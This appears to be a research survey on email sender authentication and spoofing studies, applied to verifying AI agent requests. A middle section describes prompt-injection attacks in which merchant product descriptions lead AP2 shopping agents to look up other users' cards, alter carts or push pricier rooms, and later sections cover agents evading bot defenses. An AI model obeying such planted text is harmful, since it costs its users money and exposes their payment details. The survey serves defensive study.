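| | Mail | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender publishes a key or record | Visible for SPF and DMARC, mostly hidden for DKIM | Visible for Web Bot Auth if the scanner knows the operator's domain |
| Sender asks receivers to refuse failures | Visible in the DMARC policy | Web Bot Auth has no such policy |
| Receiver checks | Not visible in DNS | Visible when an MCP server refuses a stranger, but not when a website checks signatures privately |

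The MCP study therefore provides information about receivers that a scan of DNS records can't. But it has large gaps, because FOFA and Shodan miss many servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which pass traffic on to a hidden server. Companies that protect their systems well may be more likely to hide them this way, so the study could overrepresent open servers.

Publishing a strict policy also doesn't show that an organization enforces other organizations' policies. Länge and colleagues cite a study of 47 mail providers in which 37 had their own DMARC record, but providers often didn't enforce DMARC. Belmar could publish a `reject` policy for its own domain while its mail server accepts all mail forged to look like it came from acme.example. It could also check the signatures on agent requests, log the failures, and take the bookings anyway. To find out, someone would have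 to send Belmar a forgery and see whether Belmar accepts it.

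## Spoofing experiments on mail systems

Several research teams have tested how large mail providers handle forged email. They sent the forgeries to accounts they had opened themselves, so no stranger received them.

For *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent 12 forged messages to each of 35 providers, and 33 of the providers put at least one in the inbox. The final version of the study, *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), reports a larger test from December 2017 and January 2018, in which each provider received 1,500 messages (52,500 in total). The forgeries used the names of 30 real domains, of which ten had no authentication records, ten had SPF and DKIM with the policy `none`, and ten had the policy `reject`.

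This time 34 of the 35 providers let some forgeries into the inbox. Hotmail blocked them all, but in a separate test it delivered a forgery, with a warning, when the false sender was one of the recipient's contacts.

| Provider checks | Providers | Forgeries that reached the inbox | Same, for domains with `reject` |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 16 | 39.0% | 12.5% |
| SPF, often DKIM, but not DMARC | 15 | 39.3% | 28.0% |
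| Nothing | 4 | 94.2% | 94.0% |

The last column averages the study's figures for individual providers. Hu and Wang concluded that checking DMARC had a relatively minor effect, because the overall rates in the top two rows are almost equal. But for domains with `reject`, the providers that checked DMARC let in less than half as many forgeries. Some still ignored the policy, such as Fastmail, which delivered 64% of the forgeries from `reject` domains. Ten of the 16 providers had an inbox rate of 0.00 for these forgeries.

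Plain forgeries soon became harder to deliver. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, repeated the test on 30 mail services. Of these, 23 services rejected messages that failed SPF or DMARC, and the other seven marked them as spam. Later experiments therefore focused on forgeries that pass the checks.

### Whether people heed warnings

A provider that isn't sure about a message can deliver it with a warning. In early 2018, only nine of the 35 providers showed any warning on forged mail, and only four of the 28 with a mobile app showed one in the app. Some providers' interfaces made the forgery more convincing. If the forged address belonged to one of the recipient's contacts, 25 providers added the contact's photo, name card or earlier messages. The Czech provider Seznam put a green check mark and the words "trusted address" next to a forged address.

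To test whether warnings work, Hu and Wang recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants thought they were taking a survey about their email habits. Ten days later, the researchers emailed those whose mail programs would reveal whether they had opened the message. It appeared to come from Mechanical Turk's support staff and contained a harmless link. For one group, it also included a warning that the sender was unverified.

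| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Received the message | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicked, of those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The warning may have helped, but the sample was too small to tell. More than a third of those who opened the message with the warning clicked anyway.

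The earlier version of the study also included a role-playing test, in which 425 people looked at screenshots of emails and said what they would do. Warnings significantly reduced the number who chose to click, for all four phishing messages. Hu and Wang suggest that people in the real test were caught off guard. The real test is probably a better guide to how Belmar's front desk would react on a busy morning, although it measured only clicks and not whether people would type in a password.

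After the researchers reported their results, Gmail added a more prominent warning for forged Gmail addresses. Its new mobile app also stopped showing profile photos next to unverified messages.

### Two programs, two senders

A forgery can pass every check if the program that authenticates the sender and the program that displays the sender read the message differently. Suppose a fraudster writes to Belmar and words the sender information ambiguously, so that it contains both his own address and Ana's:

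| Program | Sender it finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar's mail server | desk@crook.example | Checks crook.example, which passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| The front desk's mail program | ana@acme.example | Shows Ana's address without a warning |

The server has correctly authenticated crook.example, and the mail program displays an address that is in the message. But nobody has authenticated acme.example, the only domain the front desk sees.

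Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, looked for such disagreements at ten mail providers and in 19 mail clients, the programs and web pages in which people read their mail. They assumed that the impersonated company had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and that the receiver rejected mail that failed. An attack counted as a success only if the server reported a pass and the client showed the false address. They found 18 types of attack, in three groups:

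| Where the disagreement arises | Vulnerable providers |
|---|---|
| Between two parts of the same mail server | 6 of 10 |
| Between the mail server and the client | 10 of 10 |
| Between what a DKIM signature covers and what the client shows | 10 of 10 |

Programs disagree partly because the rules for writing a sender's address are complicated. The rules allow comments, several encodings and some obsolete features, and each program supports a different subset. Many programs also accept malformed messages so that users don't lose mail. For example, the standard requires exactly one From line, but 19 of the 29 servers and clients accepted messages with more than one. Some clients displayed the first and others the last.

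The attacks in the table's last row start with a genuine signed message. American Airlines signed the From line of its emails but not the subject, so an attacker could change the subject of a real email and send it to someone else with the signature intact. The attacker could also make email clients hide the original text.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether someone with an ordinary account could send mail as another user of the same provider. At seven of eight providers, a message with an ambiguous sender line got past the check on outgoing mail, and the provider added a valid signature. Such a message passes DMARC, so the receiver is unlikely to notice the forgery.

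Shen and colleagues tried 14 spoofing techniques on their 30 mail services and on 23 mail clients. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked three times in a row. Every service and every client was vulnerable to at least one. Ten services displayed domain names containing non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones, which lets a fraudster imitate a familiar address without forging it.

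The team also combined weaknesses at different companies. In one case, Yahoo let an account holder send a message with two sender addresses because the first was the account holder's own. iCloud's server authenticated that address, but its web page displayed the second, at paypal.com. These experiments show that a service can be fooled, but they don't measure how often criminals succeed.

### Forwarders that vouch for forgeries

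The other main cause is forwarding. A forged message that would fail if the fraudster sent it directly may pass if it arrives through a respected mail provider.

Shen and colleagues found that Alibaba Cloud, Office 365 and Yahoo added their own DKIM signatures to forwarded mail without checking that it was genuine. A fraudster could send a forged email to their own account with one of these providers, have it forwarded to another of their mailboxes, and obtain a copy with a valid signature. If the forged sender address was at the provider's own domain, the copy also passed DMARC. Alibaba replied that the DKIM standard suggests that forwarders sign mail, but acknowledged the risk.

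SPF can fail in a similar way. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, tested forwarding at 16 mail providers and four mailing-list services. Their most far-reaching attack exploited the fact that many organizations share a provider's servers. If Acme's mail is with Outlook, Acme's SPF record has to permit Outlook's servers, which also send mail for millions of other people. Outlook stopped its users from writing in Acme's name, but a forgery could come in from outside and leave again through automatic forwarding:

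1. The fraudster sends a message in Ana's name to his own Outlook account, which he has set to accept it and forward it to Belmar.
2. Outlook forwards the message and puts Ana's address on the envelope as well.
3. Belmar's server sees an envelope from acme.example and a sending server that Acme permits, so SPF passes.
4. The envelope matches the From line, so DMARC passes too, even if Acme's policy is `reject`.

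The researchers used this method to send a message from a made-up address at state.gov, the US State Department's domain, to their own Gmail inbox without triggering a warning. The method worked with six providers, including iCloud. More than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were exposed, as were 32% of US .gov domains. Czybik and colleagues had found that customers of shared web hosts could pass SPF for other customers' domains, but this method required only a personal mail account.

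Liu and colleagues found three more attacks:

- Gmail and Outlook applied looser checks to mail that well-known providers had forwarded, so some forgeries got in even though they failed SPF and DMARC.
- Zoho misread the ARC headers that certain forwarders add, and treated failed messages as genuine.
- Mailing lists could turn a forgery into a pass by putting their own domain on the envelope. If an organization ran a list under its own domain and had the policy `none`, an outsider could write to the list's members as one of their colleagues. About 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains were potentially exposed.

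Belmar can tighten its own checks, but it can't make Outlook forward mail more carefully. Outlook has less reason to act because the harm falls mainly on other companies' users.

### What the companies fixed

All three of these later teams reported their findings to the companies. The replies varied, even from the same company:

| Company | To Chen and colleagues | To Shen and colleagues | To Liu and colleagues |
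|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gmail) | Fixed two attacks at once and was investigating others | Promised fixes | Fixed the problems |
| Microsoft | Dismissed the report because the attacks rely on social engineering | Said Outlook follows the standards | Fixed part of the problem |
| Apple (iCloud) | Was working on fixes | Fixed the problems | Fixed part of the problem |
| Yahoo | Mistook the problem for a DNS error | Confirmed it but saw no immediate risk | No reply listed |
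| Zoho | Changed its servers | No reply listed | Fixed its ARC error |

Microsoft partly fixed the problem by rejecting forged mail from domains whose policy is `reject`, which should block the state.gov attack. Two smaller providers stayed exposed. Mail2World tried spam filters, which didn't solve the problem, and Runbox thought monitoring accounts after complaints was enough.

Most of these replies date from around the time each paper came out, so they don't show how the services behave today. Some fixes also risk blocking genuine mail. Mail.ru told Chen and colleagues that it couldn't yet block ambiguous addresses because too many genuine messages have unusual headers.

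### Weaknesses reported since 2024

The newest major technique is SMTP smuggling, which the researcher Timo Longin discovered in a project with the security firm SEC Consult (APNIC, 2024). It exploits a difference in how two mail servers determine where a message ends. The sending server processes the attacker's email as one message, but the receiving server splits it into two, and the attacker can choose the apparent sender of the second. That message can pass SPF and DMARC because it comes from a shared server that the false sender's domain may permit.

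Researchers publicly disclosed SMTP smuggling in 2023. According to Dark Reading's *20 Million Trusted Domains Vulnerable to Email Hosting Exploits*, security researchers warned in 2024 that some email gateways were still vulnerable to it in their default configuration. They said the wider set of flaws they had found could affect more than 50 vendors. In *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in public mail services, open-source mail software and security gateways. They also built an online service that lets administrators test their own servers.

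*FakeBehalf*, a 2024 study, is especially relevant to agents because it examines email that one party sends on behalf of another. If an assistant writes for a manager, the message can name the manager in the From line and the assistant, as delegate, in a separate Sender line. DMARC checks the domain in the From line but not in the Sender line, so a fraudster can name anyone there. In a test with 50 people, half were susceptible to false information about the delegate. The researchers also found ways to forge the author, which worked at half of the 16 providers and in all 20 mail clients they tested. They propose that receivers also verify the Sender line.

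Ambiguous From lines are still a problem too. The CERT Coordination Center's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025) warns that people with a valid account can use such lines to pose as someone else and get past SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Chen and colleagues reported the same kind of attack five years earlier. Plain forgery also persists. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) advises that mail clients can't count on DMARC being in place to block false addresses.

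### What this suggests for agent requests

None of these experiments involved agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference from mail. But an agent's request also passes through several programs, each of which may look for the sender's name in a different place. Suppose a fraudster signs a booking request with his own valid key and writes Orbit's name elsewhere in the request:

| Program at Belmar | Where it looks | Sender it finds |
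|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Signature | crook.example |
| Booking service | A field in the request body | Orbit |
| Log | User-Agent header | Orbit |

The proxy confirms that the signature is valid and passes the request on. The booking service then applies the rules for Orbit, and if Belmar later investigates, it will find Orbit in the log too. To prevent this, Belmar must base its decision on the identity it verified and show people that same identity, including on approval screens and in logs.

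Chen and colleagues suggest that the mail server give the client the verified address directly, so that the client doesn't have to work it out again. The same remedy should work here, with Belmar's proxy passing the verified name to the booking service and the log. If the proxy uses a header for this, it must first delete any header of the same name that came with the request, since otherwise the fraudster could fill it in himself.

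The forwarding attacks suggest that Belmar should be similarly cautious about agent platforms that sign everything their customers send. It should record such a platform as the relay and ask for separate evidence of the principal.

Being new gives agent protocols an advantage over mail. Mail.ru hesitated to reject ambiguous messages because many of its users would have lost genuine mail. Belmar has few agent customers so far, so it can refuse any request that names two senders instead of one.

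## Experiments with shopping and browsing agents

The mail experiments tested whether a forger could pass as someone else. A dishonest seller can mislead a buyer's own shopping agent into a bad purchase without forging anything, and every signature on that purchase will be valid. Louck and colleagues tested this on AP2, Google's payment protocol, in September 2026.

### Three attacks on AP2

They ran Google's sample software unchanged, with all four roles in a purchase on local servers and a wallet of 51 fictional users. A dishonest merchant could write anything in its product descriptions, but it couldn't touch the user's request, the wallet or the agent's own instructions. Each attack used only that text:

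| Attack | What the product description contains | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | An instruction to look up another user's payment methods | The agent asks the wallet for that user's cards | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | An instruction to alter the order | The signed cart has an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% of 50 trials |
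| Selection Whisper | A false claim, for example that the cheaper product is discontinued | The agent recommends the more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The first two rates come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's default model, and the third comes from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the three rates can't be used to rank the attacks. On the older model, Selection Whisper worked only 23.3% of the time.

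The researchers also refined the wording of their attacks over three rounds. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% to 56%. These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve against an undefended agent. A merchant who wrote one misleading sentence and never revised it would probably succeed less often.

### Why the purchase still verifies

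Suppose Ana asks for a double room, and Hotel Corso lists a standard double for €150 and a superior double for €190. In the superior room's description, Corso falsely writes that it has retired the standard room and replaced it with this one. The agent reads this and picks the superior room. Corso signs a checkout for that room at the listed price of €190. The mandates match the checkout, so every check by Corso and Ana's bank passes.

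The signatures cover what the agent chose but not why. The false sentence influenced that choice before anyone signed anything, and no mandate contains it.

If Ana is present, she still has to approve the purchase, and she might notice the higher price. But the mandates on her screen describe the room she is about to buy and don't mention the cheaper one. Louck and colleagues scored this attack by what the agent recommended, so 73.3% is not a rate of completed purchases, and they didn't test how many people would object.

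Vault Whisper avoids the mandates. The agent looks up payment methods before it has a cart, so no limit in a mandate can apply to the lookup. The attacker learns a card's alias, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", but not the full number.

AP2's limits on open mandates stop some forged carts. The researchers took corrupted carts from tests of 27 models and checked them against the kinds of limits that the sample agent for absent users sets. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a tight price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling let through all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item because the total hadn't changed.

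### Which models acted on the false claim

Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about stock, or suggested another product.

Larger models weren't safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed to resist completely, but only because a length limit had cut off its replies before the product's name. With a higher limit, the attack succeeded in 61.9% of trials.

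Models are more likely to act on a false claim than on an instruction because developers train them to ignore commands in web pages, and a claim about stock contains no command. In 7 of 90 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product, but it acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted their strongest sentence into the chat, but the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it found the same sentence on a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page lacked the sentence. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the assistant's safeguards work on text from the user but not on the same text in a product listing, where a dishonest merchant would put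 it.

### A defense that blocks two attacks

Louck and colleagues propose a set of checks called A-VIP. To stop Vault Whisper, A-VIP does not let the agent tell the wallet whose cards to look up. The agent sends only the current session number, and the wallet identifies the user from the login. In return, the agent gets a single-use token tied to one cart and one merchant.

To stop Branded Whisper, the agent's software saves each listing as the merchant displayed it, and A-VIP compares the cart with that record before payment. The items and prices must match, the quantity must fit the request, the total must add up, and the payee must be the merchant that showed the product. Both defenses worked without false alarms in the tests because they compare identities and numbers and don't interpret the merchant's text.

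The same comparisons correctly accepted all 68 carts that Selection Whisper produced, because each contained a real product at its listed price. A-VIP can only refer such a purchase to the user. It asks for confirmation if the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted honest purchases. On 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right one, the system asked for confirmation on all 16 that had no budget and none of the 8 that did.

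Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes these interruptions and leaves the protection intact. That seems too optimistic, because a false claim could move Ana from €150 to €190 a night without exceeding her €200 limit, and under the rule as they describe it, she would not be asked anything. The rule also misses a promoted product that is already the cheapest, and it works only if Ana reads the question.

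Google accepted the card-lookup problem as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. When the researchers wrote their paper, the attack still worked on the current sample software, and Google was still reviewing their separate report on false claims.

### Recognizing agents that make no claim

AP2 at least gives Belmar a signed statement to check. Many agents send none, because Web Bot Auth is voluntary. A site can then try fingerprinting, which means inferring the visitor's software from traces such as its network address, the options it offers when it opens an encrypted (TLS) connection, the browser's screen size and fonts, and how it types, scrolls and clicks.

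Three teams tested browsing agents on websites they had built for the purpose. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and the open-source Browser Use. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, 30 people and three ordinary web crawlers. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,383 visits by six agents, older scraping tools and the researchers themselves.

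Each team trained a program on some of the visits and had it name the software behind the rest. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The other columns give accuracy:

| Signals | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Not tested | Not tested | 59.6% |
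| TLS connection | Not tested | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% | Not tested |
| HTTP headers alone | Not tested | 82.0% | Not tested |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | Not tested | 93.1% |
| Typing, scrolling, clicking | 0.999 | 100% | Not tested |
| All signals in the study | 1.000 | 100% | 99.3% |

Behavior worked best because the agents didn't use a page the way people do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every agent's pointer jumped straight to the button, while people moved theirs across the screen. People also typed more slowly and less evenly. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser was identified as running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

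Network signals alone often failed to identify agents. Kang and colleagues found that these signals were nearly identical for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, and their program never correctly identified Gemini from its TLS connection or headers alone. Agents that run on a user's own computer are also hard to spot this way because they share the user's network address and often use the same version of Chrome. Agents in the cloud are usually easier to recognize, but Browser Use and Skyvern sent most of their cloud traffic through home internet connections, which hides that it comes from a data center.

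### New tasks, new agents and disguises

The near-perfect scores are for agents that were in the programs' training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the score for behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it back to at least 0.93. Wang and colleagues did not design the program to identify unfamiliar agents. It assigns every visitor to one of the seven agents or to the human group, so it would mislabel an eighth agent.

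Kang and colleagues didn't test new versions of their agents or agents that try to imitate people. Their test site may also have made the agents easier to identify, because four of the six skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs and the program's data included which pages each visitor had opened. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the network signals for "human" partly describe that one machine. A site may also want to decide before the visitor has done much, and after three requests the program's F1 score was only a little above 0.6.

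Fayolle and colleagues tested disguises by switching on the "stealth" modes that some agents offer. These modes often made the agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a browser permission setting that no normal browser uses. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-center addresses with a poor reputation, whereas its ordinary cloud mode did not. These disguises were clumsy, so their failure doesn't show that a careful one would fail.

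Recognizing an agent in the data afterwards is also easier than stopping it at the time. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defense that Fayolle and colleagues set up, including two kinds of CAPTCHA. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking options in Cloudflare's free plan, which fully blocked only one of their seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. Their own program recognized all seven agents, but they had trained it on those same seven.

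ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers that identify it, but it still couldn't get past Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that its other headers caused the failure.

### Chatbots that fetch pages as "Chrome"

Fingerprinting identifies software from its visits to a site. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used chatbots' answers to trace which visitors had collected the information. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each distinct visitor different facts. One visitor might read that Alice comes from New York, another that she comes from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had probably come through the visitor that saw that version. They required at least two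 matching facts to rule out lucky guesses.

The researchers could trace the information for 18 of the chatbots. Six of these (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated facts that the sites had shown to visitors with generic browser names such as Chrome or Safari. Kimi's answers were traced to eight different names. If Belmar sorted visitors by the User-Agent header, it would count these visitors as people.

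Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown to search-engine crawlers. In such cases a chatbot can tell Ana about Belmar's rooms without sending any request for Belmar to check. Twelve kept returning facts from the sites after the researchers took half the sites offline and used robots.txt, a file of requests to crawlers, to ask bots to stay away from the other half.

The study shows that data reached a chatbot through a visitor with a certain name, but an outside supplier could have made the visit. The researchers asked all their questions from one American university, and results might differ elsewhere. Reading a public page is also less serious than booking a room. Even so, the result shows why Belmar can't treat a missing agent name as evidence that the visitor is a person.

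### Why a fingerprint doesn't identify the principal

If Ana and Ben both use Orbit's agent, it types, scrolls and connects in the same way for both, so even with the best possible fingerprint, Belmar can tell only that the agent is Orbit's. The agent also removes some evidence about the person. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which browsing habits helped identify individual users, but when the agent does the clicking, Belmar sees the agent's habits instead.

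An open-source agent's fingerprint may not identify the operator either. Anyone can download Browser Use, so the same fingerprint could come from Orbit, Ana's laptop or a fraudster.

An agent inside Ana's own browser presents a different problem. Fayolle and colleagues note that Claude for Chrome can use the cookies already there, including those that keep her logged in. Belmar would then see Ana's account and signs of an agent. It would have good reason to think the agent was running in her browser, but not that she had asked for this booking. A misleading web page could have prompted the booking, as in the AP2 experiments.

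Fingerprints are still useful as a cross-check. If a request has Orbit's valid signature but the visitor behaves like a different program, someone may have stolen Orbit's key, or Orbit may have changed its software. Belmar could hold the booking and check with Orbit.

### Proof-of-Agentness

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) tests for a different property, whether a language model takes part in the interaction at all. The paper is concerned with junk from simple scripts, which can flood a service built for agents. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is involved, because a simple script can also use Orbit's key.

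Their test works like a CAPTCHA in reverse. The site generates a report of about 600 to 1,100 words with random names and values, then asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. The models used 1,647 tokens on average and usually took a few seconds. Xu and Li also tried to distinguish people, scripts and agents without a question, using browser properties and behavior together. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they hadn't trained on, though only 12 people took part.

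A fraudster can pay for a model to answer the question and use a script for the rest, so at best the test makes abuse more expensive. It gives Belmar no evidence about Orbit, Ana or Acme, and a fraudster's agent should pass as easily as Ana's.

### From test sites to real traffic

Researchers in a laboratory know what the agent was asked to do, and they can add one sentence to a page, leave everything else alone and see whether the agent's choice changes. In two other agent systems, Louck and colleagues found that the choice changed in 59 of 60 trials with their sentence and in none of 60 without it, which is strong evidence that the sentence caused the change. A real shop's logs couldn't show this as clearly, because the shop wouldn't know what the customer had asked for or what the agent would otherwise have bought.

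But the AP2 results don't show how many merchants write such sentences, or how many customers lose money to them. Zhou and colleagues were able to look for flaws on live MCP servers, though there is no similar count of misled purchases.

The fingerprinting results are harder to carry over to a real site, because the mix of visitors is so different. Wang and colleagues had about 7,000 visits by agents and 546 by people. Suppose Belmar has 10,000 visits, of which 100 are by agents, and its program catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people:

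| | Visits | Flagged as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 99 |
| People | 9,900 | 99 |

If Belmar blocked every visitor the program flagged, half of those turned away would be human guests and half would be agents. A flag from a program that is excellent in the laboratory could therefore be a poor reason to refuse a booking, though it might justify an extra check.

Agents also change quickly. ChatGPT Agent's browser properties varied during Wang and colleagues' tests, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. Belmar would therefore have to keep collecting new examples with reliable labels. Signed requests could supply some, since a valid signature shows which operator sent the request. But these would come only from agents that identify themselves, and a program trained on them may do worst on agents that try to hide.

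## Surveys and compulsory rules: why senders adopt authentication

Belmar can check a signature only if Orbit has chosen to sign, and Orbit may see little reason to. Owners of mail domains had a similar choice, and most put it off for years. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked mail administrators why.

### Nine mail administrators

The researchers contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine agreed to take part. Seven answered open questions in an online survey, and two gave interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. They worked for organizations such as universities, a payment system and a web host. A sample of nine is too small to show how common any reason was, and those who volunteered may have cared more about forged mail than most administrators.

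Hu and colleagues could test the mail systems of eight of the nine organizations. Seven checked incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three published both an SPF and a DMARC record of their own.

One university administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF," but very much wanted the people who wrote to the university's users to set it up. Two participants said that receivers seldom treated mail worse for coming from a domain without records.

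Others couldn't change their DNS records without going through another company or department. At large universities, departments buy email marketing tools without telling the central IT staff, who would have to find every tool before they could safely publish a strict policy. One administrator said that domain owners fear they will forget something and have their own mail rejected.

The participants disagreed about how hard the work is. The administrator at the payment company thought many people overestimate the difficulty of DKIM and don't realize how easy DMARC is. The one who described the marketing tools thought the work takes more time than many administrators have. Both could be right, since a payment company may have fewer departments sending mail on their own, and it has more to lose from forgeries.

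### Who pays and who gains

Suppose Acme publishes a `reject` policy. Its staff have to set it up, and if they overlook the payroll service, Acme's own payslips may bounce. Belmar benefits most directly, because its server can now refuse mail that forges Acme's name. Acme gains a better reputation, which matters a lot to a bank but perhaps not to a small manufacturer.

Hu and colleagues describe this with a model in which the benefit to each adopter grows as others join, while the cost falls. They give no numbers, but some invented ones show how it works. Let x be the share of domains that have already adopted:

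```
Benefit to Acme   20x
Cost to Acme      8 + 4(1 - x)

Joining pays if   20x > 8 + 4(1 - x),  so  x > 0.5
```

Setup accounts for 8 of the cost, and the rest comes from dealing with domains that haven't adopted. If every domain joined, each would gain 20 at a cost of 8. But at 20% adoption, Acme would gain 4 at a cost of 11.2, so it waits, as do the others. A penalty of more than 12 for staying out would make joining worthwhile even for the first domain. Once more than half had joined, the penalty could end.

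The model differs for a domain that sends no mail, because the benefit of joining doesn't grow with adoption. If that benefit starts below the cost, the owner will have a reason to join only if there is a lasting penalty for not joining.

The model also treats publishing and checking as one decision. Acme gains by checking the records other domains publish, but it can do that without publishing its own. Two of the organizations in the study checked incoming mail with all three protocols but published neither an SPF nor a DMARC record. Wider adoption alone may therefore give Acme only a weak reason to publish. A rule with consequences for not publishing would be a stronger reason, and governments and large mail providers have since made several such rules.

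### The US government's order of 2017

In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to authenticate their mail. DHS's *BOD 18-01* set two main deadlines:

| Deadline | What each agency domain needed |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2018 | Valid SPF and DMARC records, with at least the policy `none` and an address for reports |
| 16 October 2018 | The policy `reject` |

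The order exempted national security systems and certain defense and intelligence systems. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days, and DHS scanned their domains to verify it.

Three email security companies, Agari, Valimail and Proofpoint, counted the results. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives Agari's figures. Valimail's figures come from its *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018), and its 2017 baseline comes from MediaPost's *Half of all federal agencies are ready for DMARC*. Proofpoint's figures come from its *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*.

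| Count | Domains, October 2018 | With DMARC, 2017 | With DMARC, October 2018 | Strict policy, 2017 | Strict policy, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 1,144 | 18% | 85% | Under 10% | 74% |
| Valimail | 1,315 | 18.5% | 75% | 4% | 57% |
| Proofpoint | 1,311 | 20% | 74% | Not given | 60.5% |

Agari's shares are higher partly because its list of domains was shorter. *Twenty-Five Percent of Email "From" U.S. Federal Agencies is Fraudulent or High-Risk* reports that Agari counted more than 1,300 domains at the start of the year and that agencies closed some of them during the year. Agari found 977 domains with a record in 2018. Dividing that by Valimail's total of 1,315 domains gives 74%, almost the same as the other two counts. The same adjustment lowers Agari's share with `reject` to 65%, still above Valimail's 57%.

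The order almost certainly caused most of the increase. The share Agari measured rose from 18% to 34% by November 2017 and 47% by December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. Valimail counted 655 domains with a strict policy a week before the final deadline and about 750 the day after it. Among the million most popular domains, only 5.1% had any DMARC record in 2018. The order also required encrypted websites and better encryption of mail between servers, but neither requirement gives an agency a reason to publish a DMARC record.

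Publishing a record was easier than enforcing it. After the deadline, 18% of federal domains had a record but no strict policy, by Valimail's count. Valimail explains that a `none` policy carries no risk, but `reject` can block genuine mail from any service the owner forgot to authorize.

The domains that missed the deadline fit this explanation. Agari found 278 with no record or the policy `none`, and all but 28 of them sent mail. Some of those that sent mail may have been exempt, since 64 of the 278 belonged to the Defense Department and three intelligence bodies.

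### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft

DHS could give orders only to federal agencies. Large mailbox providers can put pressure on almost any company, because few companies can afford to lose contact with every customer who uses Gmail. Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail services in May 2025:

| | Google and Yahoo | Microsoft |
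|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Bulk senders, which for Google means about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to addresses such as Outlook.com and Hotmail |
| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both |
| DMARC | At least `none`, with SPF or DKIM aligned | At least `none`, with SPF or DKIM aligned |
| Other new demands | One-click unsubscribe for marketing mail, and few spam complaints | Similar practices recommended |

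Google phased in its penalties, first delaying some mail that broke the rules, then rejecting a share of it from April 2024, and increasing both delays and rejections in November 2025. Microsoft had planned to start by sending such mail to the junk folder, but decided shortly before the deadline to reject it instead.

These rules introduced the penalty that the administrators had said was missing. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024. The share of the top million domains using DMARC roughly doubled between 2023 and July 2026. The rules probably explain much of this growth, but perhaps not all, because DMARC was already spreading quickly before 2024.

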